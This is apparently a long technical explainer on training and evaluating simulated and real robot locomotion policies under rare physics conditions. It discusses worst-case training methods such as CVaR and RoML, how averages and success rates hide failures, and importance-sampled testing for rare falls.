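The same robot was also tested in simulation on a digital copy of 419 metres of mountain-bike trail. A policy that earned more reward for higher speeds finished in 42.7 seconds on average, but only 89 percent of its 1,000 runs succeeded. With the usual reward for speed, the robot took 75.2 seconds and succeeded every time. The comparison shows that a realistic reward can make a faster robot fall more often, as in the invented example of the two gaits. Because the two policies had different rewards, it doesn't show a failure caused by trading safety for speed under a single objective.

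### What a fall on hardware can establish

Repeating a trial on one robot mostly tests one set of physical constants. The bicycle robot's 130 consecutive laps of an indoor track are strong evidence that the policy worked with that robot on that floor, but they were not 130 independent draws of ξ. Similarly, each of Mehta and colleagues' hardware conditions had 125 trials, which covered five policies and 25 targets but only one torque or friction setting.

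If a rare regime has probability 0.001 and the training distribution matches the real world, a laboratory's only robot has a 99.9 percent chance of never being in that regime, however many trials the laboratory runs. Conditions such as temperature and floor friction do vary between trials, so extra trials help a little. The researchers would need many robots or many deliberately different setups, and more trials than any of these experiments ran, to measure how often a policy meets a rare regime.

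When a robot does fall, rare physics may also be an unlikely explanation. Suppose one robot in 1,000 has rare physics under which it always falls, and one in 20 falls because of a problem that the simulator doesn't model, such as a sagging battery. A robot that keeps falling is then about 50 times as likely to have the unmodelled problem as the rare physics.

Measuring the robot would make the cause easier to identify. Peng and colleagues report their puck's mass and size but not its friction, so nobody can tell where the real puck lay in the training range, with or without the packet of chips. Researchers could set the simulator to the measured friction, masses and delays and run the same policy in it. If the simulated robot also falls and the values are in the training range, the failure comes from physics that the policy trained on, and the training distribution shows how rare that physics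 was. If the simulated robot stays up, either the measurements are wrong or the simulator leaves out something that matters.

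## What happens when hard physics gets more weight in training

In a simulator, researchers can investigate why a policy fails by retraining it with more weight on the physics where it failed. If the failure disappears, some policy can handle that physics, and the original weighting or sampling caused the failure.

If the retrained policy no longer falls and has a higher mean return under the original distribution, the original failure was a learning failure. If it no longer falls but has a lower mean return, the result is consistent with a trade-off between average return and avoiding falls under hard physics. If the robot still falls, the task may be impossible under that physics, or the retraining may have failed.

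### Learning only from the worst episodes

The most direct way to give hard physics more weight is to collect a batch of episodes under random physics, rank them by return, and update the policy only on the lowest fraction ε. Rajeswaran and colleagues trained their steadier hoppers this way. With 240 episodes and ε = 0.1, each update uses 24 episodes and discards the other 216.

The discarded episodes include the ones where the policy did something right. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) call this problem *blindness to success* and demonstrate it in a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20 percent of episodes and takes an average of 32 points. The guard lowers the average return by 6.4 points, less than the extra steps of the long route would, so the short route has the best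 mean return and the long route has the best CVaR. But an agent that learns from its worst 5 percent of episodes doesn't discover the long route, because in those episodes it either lost points to the guard or never reached the target, and training discards any successful trip along the long route.

Learning can even stop completely. The update multiplies each episode's contribution by R − q, where R is its return and q is the cut-off for the worst fraction. If more than a fraction ε of episodes tie for the lowest return, every episode that the update uses has R = q, and the update is zero. In the maze, as many as 90 percent of episodes reached neither the target nor the guard and so had the same return. Greenberg and colleagues prove that when a fraction β of episodes tie, the chance of escaping within n updates of N episodes each is at most

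n · exp(−2N(β − ε)²)

For β = 0.25, ε = 0.05 and N = 400, that is less than one in ten million over a million updates. Peng and colleagues' pushing reward could produce such ties, because every episode in which the puck never gets near its target returns exactly −100. The hopper's reward would rarely produce them, because it depends on speed.

One remedy is to start with all the episodes and gradually shrink the fraction. Rajeswaran and colleagues similarly used every episode for the first half of training, so their hopper could already hop before they restricted training to its worst episodes.

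Learning from the worst episodes can also bias the gradient. When training for the mean, subtracting a value estimator's prediction b from every return reduces noise without changing the average update, because making some episodes more likely makes the others less likely by the same total. These changes in probability no longer cancel if the update uses only the worst episodes. Greenberg and colleagues explain in *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (2023) that the update is then right on average only if b equals q, the return cutoff for the worst episodes.

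Suppose the worst tenth of episodes return less than 1,000 and the estimator predicts 300. An episode in that tenth that returns 600 exceeds the prediction, so the update makes it more likely. The correct weight, 600 − 1,000 = −400, would make it less likely. Rajeswaran and colleagues accepted this bias to reduce noise, and their hopper still stayed up far more often.

### Ranking physics settings instead of episodes

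The bias disappears if training ranks physics settings by the policy's expected return under each one, then learns from every episode in the worst settings, including the good ones. The formula for CVaR already works this way, since it averages J(π, ξ) over the settings where J is lowest. Greenberg and colleagues prove, under continuity assumptions, that its gradient is

∇CVaR_ε(π) = (1/ε) ∫ p(ξ) ∇J(π, ξ) dξ, taken over those ξ with J(π, ξ) ≤ y_ε

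This is the ordinary gradient restricted to the hard settings. It needs no correction because changing the policy changes the probability of a fall but not the probability of a slippery floor. Settings move in and out of the worst fraction as the policy changes, but a setting that crosses the boundary has an expected return of y_ε, so swapping it for another at the boundary leaves the average the same. Within each setting, the update covers all possible outcomes, so the changes in their probabilities cancel and any choice of b leaves the gradient unbiased. If 300 is the usual return on slippery ground, an episode there that returns 600 is a success, and its actions should become more likely.

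The proof assumes that the algorithm can identify the worst settings. In practice it has to estimate them, and Greenberg and colleagues used only one run of a few episodes per setting. The worst group then includes some robots that were merely unlucky and leaves out some that were lucky under hard physics, so part of the bias can return.

### Drawing hard physics more often

Training can instead run more simulators with hard physics and learn from all of them. Greenberg and colleagues do this with RoML, a method for meta-reinforcement learning, which trains policies to adapt to each new setting from experience. In their tests with varied robot bodies, it repeated four steps:

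1. Draw a fifth of the batch from the original distribution of physics and the rest from an adjustable one, which starts out identical to it.
2. Run the policy and update it on every episode.
3. Find the fifth of the batch with the lowest returns.
4. Shift the adjustable distribution toward the physics of those episodes.

In the last step, the method weights each setting by its original probability divided by its current one. This correction keeps the sampler from favouring settings just because it already draws them often. It also lets the method estimate where the worst 5 percent begins under the original distribution, so the sampler doesn't narrow its focus further than that.

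RoML can make rare combinations of physics parameters much more common in training. For a parameter with a uniform range, it adjusts one number, which is 0.5 when draws are uniform. Raising that number to 0.75 puts about 40 percent of the adjusted draws in the top tenth of the range. If three parameters all shifted that far, episodes with all three in the top tenth would rise from one in 1,000 to about 5 percent of the whole batch. A batch of 240 would then contain about 12 such episodes on average, up from 0.24.

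However, this sampler can only tilt each parameter toward one end of its range, so it can't concentrate on failures in the middle or at both ends. It also depends on returns declining gradually toward the corner of the parameter space where the robot fails. If the robot does well everywhere except in a tiny region that is almost never sampled, the lowest fifth of the batch provides no signal for moving the sampler toward that region.

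Narayanaswami and colleagues pick hard physics for the hopper and half-cheetah with a learned predictor of return. They run 24 episodes to fit the predictor, apply it to 240 random draws of the physical parameters, and run only the 24 draws with the lowest predicted returns. This takes 48 episodes instead of 240. When only the torso mass varied, the policies roughly matched or beat Rajeswaran and colleagues' results in every case but one, a hopper trained with even fewer episodes. But the predictor was a fourth-degree polynomial, which can fit a broad decline in return much better than a narrow dip.

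RoML's oversampling changes the objective as well as the amount of hard data, because the policy update gives full weight to every extra hard episode. If the failure disappears, it is unclear which change was responsible. To test the effect of the extra data alone, an experiment would also have to reduce the weight of the oversampled episodes in the update, as Paul and colleagues did for the two target speeds of their half-cheetah.

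### A bridge in the rain

In one test in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, an agent must reach a target on the far side of an abyss. A short route crosses an uncovered bridge that rain makes slippery, and a longer route avoids the bridge. The rain is usually light and only rarely heavy. The agent has memory but isn't told how hard it is raining, and the rain has no effect until the agent steps onto the bridge, so it can't safely measure the danger in advance.

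Greenberg and colleagues compared three methods: ordinary training for the mean return, learning only from the worst 1 percent of settings, and RoML. The agent trained for the mean took the bridge and occasionally fell. The other two agents learned to take the long route and had higher CVaR returns, and RoML learned the route considerably faster than the worst-1-percent method.

RoML's mean return was also competitive with that of ordinary training, so avoiding the falls seems to have required giving up very little average return. Once the agent switched to the long route, the rain no longer affected it, and RoML's sampler gradually returned to the original weather.

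### Half-cheetahs, humanoids and ants with altered bodies

Greenberg and colleagues then varied the bodies of simulated robots. The "mass" tasks varied body mass from half to twice its default. The "body" tasks also varied head size and damping over the same range. Three further half-cheetah tasks each varied ten randomly chosen properties by factors between about 0.7 and 1.4. Ordinary training used VariBAD, a method whose network summarizes its experience of the current physics.

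The table gives the mean return over all 1,000 test settings and over the worst 5 percent of them. The researchers reported tail-only results for the half-cheetah alone.

| Task | Ordinary: mean | Ordinary: worst 5% | Tail-only: mean | Tail-only: worst 5% | RoML: mean | RoML: worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mass | 1,558 | 1,072 | 113 | 38 | 1,581 | 1,259 |
| Half-cheetah, body | 1,616 | 835 | 193 | 76 | 1,582 | 935 |
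| Half-cheetah, ten properties (a) | 1,893 | 1,126 | 263 | 120 | 1,819 | 1,227 |
| Half-cheetah, ten properties (b) | 1,984 | 1,536 | 250 | 141 | 1,950 | 1,697 |
| Half-cheetah, ten properties (c) | 1,617 | 988 | 192 | 81 | 1,616 | 999 |
| Humanoid, mass | 1,645 | 1,283 | – | – | 1,580 | 1,378 |
| Humanoid, body | 1,678 | 1,290 | – | – | 1,618 | 1,365 |
| Ant, mass | 1,473 | 1,370 | – | – | 1,475 | 1,385 |
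| Ant, body | 1,476 | 1,365 | – | – | 1,472 | 1,368 |

With tail-only learning, half-cheetahs barely ran under any physics, including the hard settings it was supposed to improve, and much longer training did not help. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the cause may be its effectively smaller batches. RoML's half-cheetahs ran well with the hard bodies, so the failure of tail-only learning did not mean that those bodies were infeasible.

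RoML raised the worst-5-percent return in all nine of these tasks, although the gains for the ant with a varied body and the third ten-property half-cheetah were smaller than the typical variation between training runs. It raised the mean only for the half-cheetah and the ant with varied mass. The half-cheetah's mean rose by 23, a small gain but probably a real one, given 30 training runs per method. Since the half-cheetah's mean and worst-5-percent returns both improved, its original weakness was at least partly a learning failure. The researchers suggest that practising on difficult settings may make learning easier in general.

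On the other seven tasks, performance in the worst settings improved but the mean fell, as expected in a trade-off. In the task with varied mass, the humanoid trained with RoML learned to handle a heavy body by leaning forward and letting gravity pull it along. Its average return rose by 95 in the worst 5 percent of settings and fell by about 73 in the other 95 percent. These changes add less than 5 to the overall mean and subtract about 70, so an algorithm that maximized the mean would favor the original gait.

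The results also depend on the underlying algorithm. When Greenberg and colleagues added RoML to PEARL, another algorithm, the varied-body half-cheetah's mean return fell from 1,655 to 1,437, while its worst-5-percent return rose only from 800 to 808. The version based on VariBAD did better on both measures, so a better policy was possible than the one the PEARL version learned.

Few of these failures seem to have been catastrophic. Even in their worst settings, the ordinary half-cheetahs earned between about half and three quarters of their mean return, and the ants earned more than 90 percent. The experiment is better evidence about how weighting affects training than about how to prevent falls.

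The choice of which settings to oversample also has to be updated as the policy learns. Greenberg and colleagues tried a simpler sampler that found the five worst settings among the first 100 and drew only from those for the rest of training. On the four half-cheetah tasks they tested, it did no better than ordinary training, and sometimes worse. Five settings may have been too few, but the settings that are hardest for an untrained policy may also differ from those that make a trained one fail.

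### When the hardest physics is impossible

Extra weight does not help with physics under which no policy can succeed. If 5 percent of training draws were ice too slippery for any gait, the worst 5 percent of settings would all be ice. A method that trained only on those settings would leave out slippery floors that the robot could learn to handle. RoML also draws from the original distribution, which limits this harm but does not remove it.

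Choosing physics by regret instead of return would avoid the problem in principle, because no policy can do better on the ice. But PAIRED, which uses estimated regret, did badly in Greenberg and colleagues' tests. On the half-cheetah with varied mass, it had a mean return of 662 and a worst-5-percent return of 438, both far below ordinary training. The researchers found that PAIRED didn't adapt well to tasks of this kind, so the result is little evidence for or against regret as a criterion.

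Concentrating training on the single worst case usually has even greater drawbacks. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, conclude from earlier meta-learning experiments that it sacrifices too much average performance and needs special techniques to keep training stable. Their evidence is not from robotics, but Tanabe and colleagues' half-cheetah with varied friction also lost about 2,000 in average return without improving its worst case.

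### Reweighting simulators in 2026

Recent work tries to limit these costs by restricting how far the weights can move. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, train on a fixed set of simulators and give simulator k the weight

w_k = ρ_k exp(−βh_k) / Σ_j ρ_j exp(−βh_j)

where ρ_k is its original weight and h_k is the value estimator's prediction of how well the policy will do there. A larger β moves more weight to the simulators with low predictions. The method chooses β so that the relative entropy, Σ w_k ln(w_k/ρ_k), stays at a set budget. Raising one regime from a weight of 0.001 to 0.1 and scaling down all the others equally would take a budget of about 0.37.

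Like any training on a fixed set of simulators, this method can't help with physics missing from the set. It also relies on the value estimator, so it would give too little weight to a regime where the estimator failed to predict falls.

Kim and Sreenath combine this reweighting with a second component that makes training more pessimistic about what happens after each action. They tested a simulated walker by varying its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, so the tests did not include combinations of extreme values. Training covered scale factors from 0.8 to 1.2. Between 0.9 and 1.1, the full method did about as well as a version that sampled the simulators without reweighting. Outside that range it did better, so reweighting seems to have helped near the edges of the training range as well as beyond them.

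They also tested a quadrotor carrying a payload on a flexible cable. The "familiar physics" column below gives the tracking error within the training ranges. The other columns are for a payload twice as heavy and a cable twice as long as the training maximum, with stronger disturbances.

| Training | Error, familiar physics | Error, harder physics | Crashes, harder physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
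| Ordinary randomization | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| Worst episodes only | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

Learning only from the worst episodes produced about a sixth more error under familiar physics than ordinary randomization did, and it did not reduce crashes. The new method avoided both problems, but its advantage in the quadrotor test was outside the training range, and the test doesn't separate the effects of the method's two components. Kim and Sreenath report crash rates of 12 and 16 percent from 20 episodes, but neither rate corresponds to a whole number of crashes. Even with no crashes in 20 episodes, the true rate could be as high as about 14 percent.

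### Wider ranges and cautious walking

Engineers who worry about hard physics often widen the training ranges. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a simulated TOCABI, a humanoid 180 centimetres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. They trained it with narrow, reference and wide ranges, then told it to walk forward at 0.8 metres per second under normal physics.

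| Ranges | Friction and link mass, relative to default | Longest delay | Forward-speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8 to 1.2 | 5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Reference | 0.6 to 1.4 | 10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4 to 1.6 | 15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

The wide ranges increased the error by about a third, which Cha and colleagues attribute to overly cautious behaviour. Sideways and turning performance hardly changed. The narrow ranges did even worse, perhaps because the test used a different simulator from training and the narrow ranges did not cover the differences between the two. The comparison measures only how wider ranges affect performance under normal physics, not how many falls they prevent.

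Another experiment in the same study suggests that a humanoid can become safer without this drawback. The humanoid trained with ordinary randomization failed in 120 of 2,048 trials when its physics was drawn at random from its own reference training ranges. Cha and colleagues trained another with fixed friction and mass, but disturbed its joints with torques from small neural networks whose weights they redrew at random for each episode. It failed in only 6 of 2,048 trials under the same ranges, so nearly all of the first humanoid's failures must have been avoidable. Under normal physics, it also followed forward, backward and sideways speed commands more accurately and was only slightly worse at turning. The study does not give mean returns over the training distribution, but these results point to learning failures more than to a trade-off.

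## How average returns and success rates hide these failures

Suppose a robot has two candidate policies. The first fails in 3 percent of episodes whatever the physics. The second fails in 1 percent of episodes under most physics, but it always fails in a regime that occurs in 2 percent of episodes. Its overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98 percent, so the two policies have success rates of 97.0 and 97.02 percent.

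If the company sells 1,000 robots and each makes 100 attempts, the first policy fails about 3,000 times and the second about 2,980. With the first policy, nearly every owner sees a few failures. With the second, most see one or none, but about 20 own a robot that never works. Tanabe and colleagues describe a realistic case like this, in which one controller runs many mass-produced robot arms. Small manufacturing errors give each arm its own physics, which stays the same from one attempt to the next.

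### What each average removes

Researchers often compute a published score by averaging over the episodes run under each physics setting, then over many settings, several training runs and sometimes several tasks.

Averaging over episodes mixes falls with good runs. A hopper with a mean return of 1,500 over 30 episodes may have hopped slowly in all 30, or hopped well in 15 and fallen immediately in the other 15. Even a worst-case return is usually an average over episodes. In their sweeps, Tanabe and colleagues averaged 30 episodes at each setting and took the lowest average as the worst case. A robot that fell in three of the 30 episodes at one setting would lose only about a tenth of its return there, so that setting might not look bad.

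Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Cha and colleagues ran their humanoid for 20 seconds at a commanded 0.4 metres per second, or about 8 metres of walking. With ordinary domain randomization, its sideways drift averaged only 1.7 centimetres, but the standard deviation was 2.03 metres.

Averaging speed over time can also make a fall look like slow walking. In another test by Cha and colleagues, humanoids with altered feet had to walk for 60 seconds on soft, rough ground. Those trained with random forces at the joints averaged 0.31 metres per second, and those trained with the team's own method averaged 0.47. Two of the three humanoids in the slower group fell, one after 12 seconds and one after 52, while all three in the faster group stayed up.

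Averaging over physics removes the difference between the company's two policies. The humanoid that failed in 120 of 2,048 random draws has a success rate of 94.1 percent. The rate would be the same whether every robot fell about once in 17 attempts or one robot in 17 fell every time.

Averaging over training runs before finding the worst case can hide failures. For example, ten policies might each return 3,000 under every physics setting except one, where they return zero, with a different bad setting for each policy. Averaging the ten returns at each setting and then taking the lowest average gives 2,700. Taking each policy's lowest return and then averaging gives zero. The second calculation is the relevant one because a robot runs only one policy.

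Averages over tasks can hide the failure of a whole robot. Zouitine and colleagues rescale the worst-case return v on each task to

(v − v_default) / |v_worst-case training − v_default|

so that training on default physics scores 0 and worst-case training scores 1. Domain randomization scores 0.52 on average over five tasks, as if it gave about half the benefit of worst-case training. But it scores 1.07 on the half-cheetah, 0.06 on the ant and 0.04 on a humanoid that has to stand up from the floor. The hopper's score of 0.86 is misleading in another way, because the hoppers from both methods fell in their worst cases. The score only shows that one very low return was close to another.

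### Spread between training runs

Many papers report a standard deviation with the average return. It usually measures how much the average differs between training runs with different random seeds. It does not measure how much the return varies with the physics, because each run's returns have already been averaged over the physics. The standard deviation can therefore be small even if every run produces a policy that falls on slippery ground.

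The ant shows how large the difference can be. In Zouitine and colleagues' results, its average under domain randomization is 1.65 ± 0.05 on the rescaled measure, or about 7,500 ± 150 in ordinary return. Yet its worst-case return was only 20. (Their text calls the ± figures variances, but the notation suggests standard deviations.)

The standard deviation of returns across physics draws would be more useful, but it does not show how the bad returns are distributed. A policy that returns 3,000 in 98 percent of draws and 0 in the rest has a mean of 2,940 and a standard deviation of 420. It would fall below 1,260 in about 2,000 of 100,000 draws, while a policy with the same mean and standard deviation but bell-shaped returns would do so in only about three.

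### A mean that drops the lowest quarter

Some statistics remove poor results on purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) proposes the interquartile mean, which pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

The statistic is meant for comparing learning algorithms that each have only about three to ten training runs per task. With so few runs, one very lucky or unlucky run can greatly shift an ordinary mean, and the paper criticizes published comparisons for ignoring this uncertainty. In its Atari study, each run's score is already an average over 100 episodes, so the trimming removes unusual runs rather than individual failed episodes.

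The interquartile mean doesn't measure whether a robot is safe to use, because it drops the lowest quarter of scores. If engineers applied it to returns under different physics, a policy that failed completely in a quarter of the settings could score the same as one that never failed. The same paper also describes performance profiles, which plot the fraction of runs that score above each possible value. If engineers plotted physics settings instead of runs, the profile of the company's second policy would have a visible step at the low scores, where 2 percent of the settings fall.

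### How many trials a rare regime takes

If a regime has probability p, n independent random draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a regime with probability 2 percent, the chance that fifty draws all miss it is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent. It takes 149 draws to have a 95 percent chance of sampling it at least once.

| Probability of the regime | Chance that 50 draws miss it | Chance that 2,048 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of a visit |
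|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | 36% | practically zero | 149 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 13% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 81% | 29,956 |

The same formula shows which failure rates a test without failures can rule out. If a policy passes all n trials, the highest failure rate p that would produce that result 5 percent of the time satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/n. Fifty successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 6 percent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

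The 3/n rule bounds only the average failure rate over the tested distribution, and it requires the physics to be sampled independently for each trial. Even if that average is proven to be below 1 in 1,000, just under one robot in 1,000 could still fail every time.

Evaluators can also run trials in a rare regime without noticing it. In 149 trials, each of the company's policies would fail four or five times. Telling them apart by their overall success rates would take nearly six million trials per policy, and the second policy would score higher.

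Repeating the failures takes far fewer trials. If the engineers record the physics of every failed trial and run each of those settings ten more times, they need fewer than 50 extra trials. The first policy would fail in about 3 percent of the repeats. About two thirds of the second policy's original failures would come from its bad regime, and it would fail all ten repeats of each of those settings. In simulation, engineers can also test rare regimes with fewer trials by sampling them more often and then reweighting the results to correct for the extra sampling, which is called importance sampling.

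### Choosing the policy with the best average

Engineers often train several policies, or save several versions of one, and keep the one with the best score. Under that rule, the company would choose its second policy. An engineer applying the rule to Rajeswaran and colleagues' hopper policies would choose the one with a mean return of 3,224 and a 10th percentile of 1,354 over the one with a mean of 3,063 and a 10th percentile of 2,848.

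Small tests make the problem worse because engineers who choose the policy with the best score are partly selecting for luck. Suppose there are ten candidates like the second policy, each with its own 2 percent regime where it always fails. Each has a 22 percent chance (0.9702⁵⁰) of passing all 50 of its random trials, so the chance that at least one of the ten gets a perfect score is about 92 percent. Testing the winner on 50 new draws gives a fairer estimate of its success rate, but the chance that none of those draws falls in its bad regime is still 36 percent.

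### Tests that flatter a policy

If the threshold for success is low, a robot can fall and still be counted as successful. The method of Tiboni and colleagues, for example, lets engineers define success as a return above a threshold. If they set the threshold at 1,000 for a hopper that earns about 3.5 per step, the hopper could fall after 290 steps and still pass. Success rates are also hard to compare when studies define success differently. A push that ends 5 centimetres from the target would have been a success in Peng and colleagues' tests but a failure in Tiboni and colleagues'.

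Some averages leave out failed episodes. Jenelten and colleagues report an average trail time of 42.7 seconds for the bicycle robot, but they count only the runs it survived, so the 11 percent of runs that failed do not affect the average.

Tests that use only the simulator's default physics miss failures that occur under harder conditions. Cha and colleagues commanded humanoids to walk at 0.8 metres per second in three versions of a simulator. Humanoids trained with ordinary randomization averaged 0.42 metres per second with default joints, and 0.17 with joint damping and friction losses at the top of the randomized range. With springs added to the joints, which training had not included, two of three humanoids collapsed and the third made no progress.

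The choice of test can reverse the ranking of two training methods. Over the 2,048 random draws, humanoids trained with ordinary randomization succeeded 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 82.3 percent for those trained with random joint forces. With high damping and friction losses, the ones trained with random forces walked much faster, at 0.63 metres per second. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different simulators and commanded speeds, but a paper that published only one of them would mislead readers about which method is more robust.

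A test distribution narrower than reality has a similar effect. Suppose a policy succeeds in 97 percent of tests, but a tenth of real floors are more slippery than any floor in the test, and it fails on half of those. Its real success rate is then about 92 percent. The test range can also become too narrow over time. Tanabe and colleagues point out that wear and replacement parts change a robot's physics, so a range based on new robots may not fit old ones.

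Readers need the exact ranges to judge how hard a test was. Cha and colleagues also tested their humanoids with ranges 10 percent wider than in training, and the success rate with ordinary randomization fell from 94.1 to 89.5 percent. They say the friction in this test, 0.7 to 1.3 times the default, was well outside the training range. But their list of training ranges gives 0.6 to 1.4, so friction may have been less extreme in the test than in training.

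### What six papers from 2026 measured

Recent papers vary widely in how much they report about individual conditions. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) trains a soft four-legged robot with suction cups while varying its link masses, joint stiffness and damping, actuator lag, and suction force.

| Work | Conditions tested | Results given |
|---|---|---|
| *GzDRL* | 1,000 episodes with random physics | Mean return and its spread |
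| Cha and colleagues | 2,048 random draws, plus a few chosen settings | One success rate per method for the draws, speeds for the chosen settings |
| Jenelten and colleagues | Default physics, 1,000 runs | Success rates on individual tracks |
| *SENSE-STEP* | Different slopes | Reward averaged over three training runs, speed at each slope |
| Kim and Sreenath | One parameter at a time for a walker, one harder setting for a quadrotor | Performance as each parameter changes, tracking error and crash rate |
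| Yonezawa and colleagues | 100 random draws and all 256 corners of the range | Average error over the draws, error at one corner |

These six are a convenience sample of work on randomized physics, so they can't show how common each practice is, only that researchers still publish pooled averages and that some already break their results down by condition. The corner tests are the most direct check on rare combinations. A breakdown by slope is also useful, and the same kind of chart would work for a parameter the robot can't see, such as suction force.

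### Measures that reveal a bad regime

The same two policies can rank in opposite orders under different measures. In the table, each of the company's policies earns 3,000 for a success and nothing for a failure. "Over physics" means the engineers average many episodes under each physics setting, then compare the settings.

| Measure | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 2,910 | 2,911 |
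| 1st percentile of single episodes | 0 | 0 |
| 10th percentile over physics | 2,910 | 2,970 |
| CVaR over physics, ε = 0.1 | 2,910 | 2,376 |
| 1st percentile over physics | 2,910 | 0 |
| Worst-case return | 2,910 | 0 |

Both policies fail in about 3 percent of episodes, so percentiles computed over single episodes cannot distinguish them. Only repeated episodes under the same physics show that the second policy's failures are concentrated in one set of conditions.

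The simplest improvement is to report results by regime, with the number of trials in each. In simulation this needs no new trials, because the simulator sets the physics of every episode. About 205 of Cha and colleagues' 2,048 draws would have friction in the lowest tenth of its range. If friction had no effect on falling, those draws would account for about 12 of the 120 failures, give or take three or four. If they accounted for 30, that would be strong evidence that low friction makes falls more likely.

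The breakdown has little data on combinations of parameters. Only about 20 of the 2,048 draws would have two given parameters both in their lowest tenths, and only about two would have three given parameters there. Seven parameters also have 84 two-parameter corners, so a few will look bad by chance. Looking at one parameter at a time can also understate a failure. If a robot always falls when friction and damping are both in their lowest 14 percent, which happens in about 2 percent of draws, and falls 1 percent of the time otherwise, it will fall in only about 15 percent of all draws with friction in its lowest 14 percent. Two-parameter maps, like the one Rajeswaran and colleagues drew for the hopper, would make such a corner easier to see.

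A low percentile is a compact summary and is less sensitive to a single outlier than the minimum. Rajeswaran and colleagues used the 10th percentile as a stand-in for the worst case. They also plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles of return at each torso mass, which shows how much episodes vary under the same physics. But a 10th percentile over physics can miss any regime with a probability below 10 percent, and in the table it ranks the second policy higher. The 1st percentile would reveal that policy's bad regime, but estimating it takes a large test. With 1,000 physics settings and ten episodes in each, the test would need 10,000 episodes, and only about ten settings would lie below the 1st percentile.

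Publishing the worst tested case and its parameters lets other researchers reproduce the failure and judge whether a real robot could have that physics. Rerunning the case on new episodes removes the part of the low score that came from bad luck. The true worst case may still have a lower return. Tanabe and colleagues explain that return can have several separate low points across the parameter range, so a search that keeps moving toward lower returns may stop at a mild one. They call finding the true minimum intractable in general.

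A policy with a good worst case can still perform poorly on average. Zouitine and colleagues trained policies against an adversary that pushed on the robot's body. On their rescaled measure, these policies averaged 0.33 for the worst case, which is better than policies trained on default physics, but −0.30 for average return, which is worse than those policies. The researchers cite these policies as an example of robust training that produces policies of little practical use, so reports should give both the worst case and the mean.

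A low return is hard to interpret without an estimate of its gap to the best achievable return. Lanier and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to estimate that gap across a whole grid of physics settings, but engineers could train specialist policies for only the worst few settings found in a test. Seven runs at each of five settings would total 35. If a specialist succeeds, the original failure deserves attention, though a single policy for all the settings may still be unable to match the specialist. If all seven runs at a setting fail, it remains unclear whether the task is feasible there.

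## Tests designed to find rare failures

Engineers who want to repair a policy need at least one example of conditions that make the robot fall, while anyone deciding whether to use the robot needs to know how often it will fall. Random testing is a poor way to get either when falls are rare. A targeted search for an example can stop at the first fall, but an estimate of the failure rate is harder to speed up because it has to account for every condition that causes falls.

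In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used one network both to search for failures and to estimate the probability of failure. The network predicts, before an episode starts, how likely the policy is to fail in it.

### A humanoid that fell once in 110,000 episodes

They trained five simulated humanoids to stay standing from a given starting posture, and counted a fall whenever the head dropped below a set height. Training took at most 300,000 episodes. After training, the median humanoid fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. A tester would need more random episodes than training had used to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one fall.

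The finished policy almost never falls, so Uesato and colleagues trained their fall predictor on data from the last 200,000 training episodes, when earlier versions of the policy, some with random noise added to their actions, fell more often. The predictor takes as input the starting posture, the stage of training and the amount of noise. To choose each test, the method draws 10,000 postures, scores them with the predictor and simulates only the one with the highest predicted risk. Scoring a posture takes far less computation than simulating an episode.

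The guided search needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. It took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, while random testing would have taken about 77 hours.

They also tried restarting the humanoids from postures that had caused falls in training, which took a median of 10,000 episodes. One humanoid no longer fell from any of those postures but still fell from others, so passing a retest of old failures does not show that a policy has no other failures.

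Rare falls also make it hard to choose between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved during training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, even with a budget of 500,000 episodes, so it could not rank those 36. The predictor-guided test selected a version that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so the last version would also have been a poor choice.

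### Correcting for the choice of tests

Finding a fall in 33 chosen episodes does not show how often the robot falls in ordinary ones. *Importance sampling* makes that correction. Let x be the condition that the tester controls, such as the starting posture or the physics, and let f(x) be the probability of failure under it. Conditions normally occur with distribution p(x), but the tester draws them from another distribution, q(x). After n episodes, the estimated failure rate is

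F̂ = (1/n) Σ_t [ p(x_t) / q(x_t) ] C_t

where C_t is 1 if episode t ended in failure and 0 otherwise. If the tester draws a condition ten times as often as it normally occurs, each failure there counts for a tenth. The estimate is right on average for any q that doesn't exclude a condition under which the policy can fail.

Some choices of q give much less noise than others. Uesato and colleagues prove that the best q is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Because f is not known in advance, they replace it with the predictor. To sample from the resulting q, they draw a condition from p and keep it with probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk.

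Suppose a robot always falls under physics that occurs with probability 0.001, and otherwise falls once in 10,000 episodes. Its overall failure rate is about 0.0011.

| | Rare physics | All other physics |
|---|---|---|
| Normal probability | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Chance of a fall | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of keeping a draw | 1 | 0.01 |
| Share of test episodes | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Weight of each fall | 0.011 | 1.1 |

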